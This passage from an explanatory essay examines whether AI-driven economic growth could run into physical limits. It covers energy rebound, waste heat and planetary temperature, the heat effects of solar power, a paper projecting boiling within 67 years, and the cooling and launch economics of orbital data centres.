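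These figures don't show that energy efficiency caused the growth. Electricity is about 7% of the cost of running an AI server, so a 40% gain in efficiency lowers total cost by only 2%. Better models, cheaper chips and heavy investment must explain most of the new demand. Rebound is easier to see at a data centre with a fixed grid connection, where a company that installs more efficient chips will usually install more of them and use as much power as before.

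Rebound reduces energy savings but raises output. In the identity, a data centre that does twice the computing with the same power has doubled its output per unit of energy, and rebound means that the company takes the whole gain as extra output. This would benefit an economy short of energy, and is a drawback only if the economy must also limit its heat.

### Can value grow without more energy?

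Even after energy use and engineering efficiency reached their limits, output could still grow if people valued the results more. The physicist Tom Murphy argues that this growth can't continue indefinitely. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post, quotes Murphy's estimate that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, the Earth would emit as much energy as the Sun by the year 3410. So growth in energy use has to end long before then.

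Murphy then supposes that energy use stays constant while output keeps growing, through goods and services that need hardly any energy. Energy's share of spending would shrink towards zero, and energy would eventually become so cheap relative to incomes that one person could buy the world's whole supply. Murphy finds this absurd because energy is scarce and everybody needs it. Murphy concludes that energy's share must stop falling at some point, and that growth would then stop too.

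Economists can accept that energy's share of output has a minimum without accepting that growth must stop. In the earlier Cobb–Douglas example, the price of a fixed energy supply rises as fast as output, so energy's share always stays at 5% and nobody could buy the whole supply, however rich people became.

Economists also point out that real GDP measures more than the quantity of physical things. If a hospital replaces a treatment with one that costs the same and cures twice as many patients, output rises, at least when statisticians measure quality properly. A better film or bridge design needn't use more energy than a worse one, and no known physical law limits how much better it could be.

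This reply depends on how people spend their money. Suppose physical goods take half of all spending and their output can't grow, while everything else improves by 4% a year. Real GDP grows by 2% a year as long as each half keeps its share of spending. If better films are a poor substitute for food, houses and travel, people will spend a growing share of their money on physical goods as their incomes rise. Once those goods take 90% of spending, real GDP grows by only 0.4% a year.

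Murphy's conclusion therefore holds if people treat physical and other goods as complements, but not if the two are good enough substitutes. Which is true depends on people's preferences, not on physics. Even if economic value can grow without limit while energy use stays constant, explosive growth would require world output per unit of energy to rise by 30% a year. It rose by only about 1% in 2024.

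### How the Earth loses heat

Nearly all the energy people use soon becomes heat. A car, for example, turns petrol into motion, which its brakes, its tyres and the surrounding air turn into heat. On the ground, air and water carry the heat away, but a planet can lose heat to space only by radiating it, mostly as infrared light, because space has no air or water to carry it away.

A warmer object radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature in kelvin. If people release more heat, the Earth therefore warms until it radiates as much as it receives. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, write this balance for each square metre of the Earth's surface as

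$$\frac{S}{4}(1-A) + Q = \tau\,\sigma_B\,T^4$$

$S$ is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre. Dividing $S$ by four averages it over the whole globe, day and night. $A$ is the albedo, the fraction of sunlight that the Earth reflects. It is 30%, so the Earth absorbs an average of 238 watts per square metre. $Q$ is the waste heat from human activity, $\tau$ represents the heat-trapping effect of the atmosphere, and $\sigma_B$ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to radiation.

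The world uses about 633 exajoules of energy a year, or an average of 20 terawatts. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is 0.04 watts per square metre. Balbi and Lingam compare this with 2.7 watts per square metre from the greenhouse gases people have added. Waste heat therefore hardly affects the world's climate now, although it already warms some large cities.

If energy use rose a hundredfold, waste heat would reach almost 4 watts per square metre, about the same warming effect as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. A hundredfold rise would take about 31 years at 15% annual growth and 230 years at 2%, with continuous compounding. The table applies the formula to larger increases and lists effects that Balbi and Lingam take from other research.

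| Warming, before feedbacks | Comparable or expected effect | Energy use, as a multiple of today's | Years at 2% growth | Years at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 °C | Doubled carbon dioxide | 100 | 230 | 31 |
| 6 °C | Possible worldwide collapse of biodiversity | 520 | 313 | 42 |
| 12 °C | Large areas too hot for people | 1,070 | 349 | 47 |
| 42 °C | The Earth starts to lose its water | 4,400 | 419 | 56 |
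| 85 °C | Average surface temperature reaches 100 °C | 11,000 | 465 | 62 |

These figures overstate how much energy people could safely use, because warming puts more water vapour in the air and melts ice, and both cause further warming. Climate scientists' best estimate is that doubling carbon dioxide eventually warms the Earth by about 3 °C, two and a half times the table's 1.2 °C. If the same ratio held for larger increases, 6 °C of warming would take only about 200 times today's energy use. Balbi and Lingam tested the formula on the waste heat projected for the United States and western Europe in 2100. It gave 0.36 °C of warming, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

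The equation sets no maximum on how much heat the Earth can release, since a warmer planet radiates more, though Zhu and Zhu describe the Earth's heat outlet as already close to its maximum capacity. The limit on energy use is the temperature that people and ecosystems can tolerate. Zhu and Zhu may be right that ecosystems would fail suddenly, but they don't say how much heat would be too much.

People could also raise the limit on waste heat by cooling the Earth. Removing all the greenhouse gases they have added would offset the heat from nearly 70 times today's energy use. Reflecting about 1% more of the incoming sunlight back into space would offset a hundredfold rise in energy use, though it would change rainfall and would have to continue as long as the heat did. The oceans would also delay much of the warming by decades. A short boom could therefore end before people felt the full warming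 it caused, which would make the limit easier to overshoot.

At 30% annual growth, energy use would take about 18 years to rise a hundredfold, so waste heat would barely constrain the early years of an explosive boom. By Binder's estimate, giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take a little more than ten times today's physical output, and the heat from ten times today's energy use would be only 0.4 watts per square metre.

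### Does solar power avoid the problem?

Coal, gas and nuclear power release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the ground. Solar panels use light that was already reaching the Earth, so Zhu and Zhu call solar power thermodynamically safe, but they leave out the light that the ground would have reflected. A dark panel on pale sand absorbs more sunlight than the sand did, and the extra energy eventually becomes heat, either at the panel or wherever someone uses its electricity.

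Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black panels, converting all the sunlight they absorb, would add about 0.3 joules of heat for each joule they supplied. Real panels convert much less. In a desert that reflects 35% of sunlight, a panel that turns 20% into electricity and reflects 10% would absorb an extra 25% of the sunlight, or 1.25 joules for each joule of electricity. On ground that also reflects 10%, the same panel would add no heat. A nuclear power station releases about three joules of heat for each joule of electricity it delivers, so solar power adds less heat in both places, but the benefit depends heavily on the ground and on the panel's efficiency.

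Solar power also needs land. With Binder's plastic film, supplying a hundredfold rise in energy use would take about a third of the Earth's land. Covering the whole planet with perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27 °C before feedbacks. So solar power can raise the heat limit severalfold, but land would start to run short at about the point where waste heat from other sources would become a serious problem.

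Collecting sunlight in space and beaming the power down would not help with heat, because that sunlight would otherwise have missed the Earth. All of it would count as new heat, like heat from nuclear fuel.

### Boiling in 67 years

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, published in April 2026, warns that the Earth's surface could reach boiling point in 67 years if energy use grows by 15% a year. Robert Nachtrieb, of the MIT Sloan School of Management, and Steven Smith, of the rocket company Blue Origin, wrote the paper. Blue Origin would benefit from the next step they suggest, solar collectors in space, which is a reason to check their calculation but not to dismiss it.

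Energy use would have to grow about 22,000-fold for its waste heat to become unbearable. The natural logarithm of 22,000 is 10, so at a continuous rate of 0.15 a year this would take 10/0.15, or 67 years. Fuel would last much longer. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans hold enough deuterium, a form of hydrogen that fusion reactors might burn, for almost 150 years of such growth.

The equations put the date too late because they leave out the greenhouse effect and so start from an average temperature of about −18 °C instead of the actual 15 °C. Starting from 15 °C gives 62 years, the figure in the table. *The Kelvin Limit* also points out that the Earth would be uninhabitable well before its surface boiled.

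The growth rate is a much larger problem. Data centres' power demand grew by 15% a year over the five years to 2024, but Nachtrieb and Smith apply that rate to all 633 exajoules, most of which goes to transport, heating and industry. Total energy use has grown by only about 2% a year since 1964. (*The Kelvin Limit* mistakenly assumes that Nachtrieb and Smith started from data centres alone.)

Data centres used an average of 55 gigawatts in 2025, about one 360th of world energy use. If their use grew 15% a year, it would take 39 years to match what the whole world uses today. Starting from data centres rather than total world energy use therefore delays boiling from 67 years to about 106, and delays a warming effect like that of doubled carbon dioxide from 31 years to about 70. If only AI data centres grew this fast, starting from 30 gigawatts, the delay would be 43 years. The paper's simulation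 lets AI and other demand grow at different rates, but the 67-year figure comes from the simpler formula.

Total energy use could grow by 15% a year or more if AI and robots automated most physical work. Under the relationships described earlier, output growth of 30% a year would raise energy use by roughly 20% to 27% a year, so 67 years isn't absurd for such an economy. But that energy growth would come from automating factories and construction, and the growth of data centres isn't evidence that this automation is coming.

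### Moving computers into orbit

If computing ever produced a large share of the world's heat, people could move the computers off the Earth. Zhu and Zhu think of orbit as a quarantine zone for heat. The companies now trying to put computers there have more immediate reasons, such as constant sunlight and no wait for a grid connection.

Computers are harder to cool in space than on the ground, even though space is cold. A data centre on the ground passes its heat to moving air or water, while a satellite has to radiate it from large panels. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, calculates that a radiator at 350 kelvin (77 °C) emits about 650 watts per square metre. The radiator also absorbs heat from sunlight and the Earth, and the satellite needs power for more than its chips. Turyshev therefore calculates that each megawatt of computing requires 2,500 square metres of radiator and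 5,640 square metres of solar panels.

Hotter radiators can be smaller. Raising their temperature by 10%, to 385 kelvin, would cut the ideal area by almost a third. But heat flows only from hot to cold, so the chips would have to run even hotter than the radiators, and high temperatures make chips less efficient and shorten their lives. In simulations described in *Space-CIM* (2026), small radiators left hot spots on the processor and its memory, so the processor had to slow down. Radiators also need separate sections to survive punctures from debris, and this adds weight.

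Several designs are meant to make cooling easier. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) spreads the computers across small units, each with a two-by-three-metre radiator that removes about two kilowatts of heat. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) puts the chips directly behind the solar cells and uses the back of the same panel as the radiator, so it doesn't need a separate one.

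Cooling is therefore possible, but it adds to the weight that rockets must lift. Turyshev estimates a total mass of 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt of computing. Comparable infrastructure on the ground costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, an orbital system could match that only if building and launching it cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. The public price of a Falcon 9 launch alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times as much. Much cheaper rockets could change this result. Orbital computers may also become economical sooner for work such as processing images from other satellites, where less data has to travel to the ground.

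Companies are testing data centres in orbit on a small scale. Google launched its first test satellite on 1 October 2026 for a year of experiments (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Google is taking the data center race off-planet*). In November it signed a deal with Blue Origin to launch satellite data centres (Bonk, 2026, *Google signs deal with Blue Origin to send satellite data centers*). SpaceX has designed a 150-kilowatt satellite, but its economics remain unproven (Tech Times, 2026, *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling*). SpaceX also plans to launch a system with 72 Nvidia AI chips in 2027 (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth*). Replacing the 55 gigawatts that data centres now use would take more than 360,000 satellites of 150 kilowatts each.

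Launching an orbital data centre releases heat on the Earth, and Zhu and Zhu argue that the data centre must last long enough to make up for it. A rough calculation suggests that this is feasible. If a rocket burns 1,000 tonnes of methane to lift 100 tonnes, it uses about 500 megajoules per kilogram of payload. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, the launch releases as much heat as the computer would produce in about eight months. Making the satellite also takes energy, but a few years of operation could probably make up for both.

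The larger drawback is that moving data centres to orbit removes only the heat from computing. Data centres produce less than 0.3% of the world's waste heat, and an automated economy would still need factories, farms, homes and transport on the ground. To expand physical production beyond the Earth's heat limit, that economy would have to move its factories too, and people would have to value what those factories made in space. Even then, by Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, energy use growing by 15% a year would match the Sun's entire output in about 200 years.
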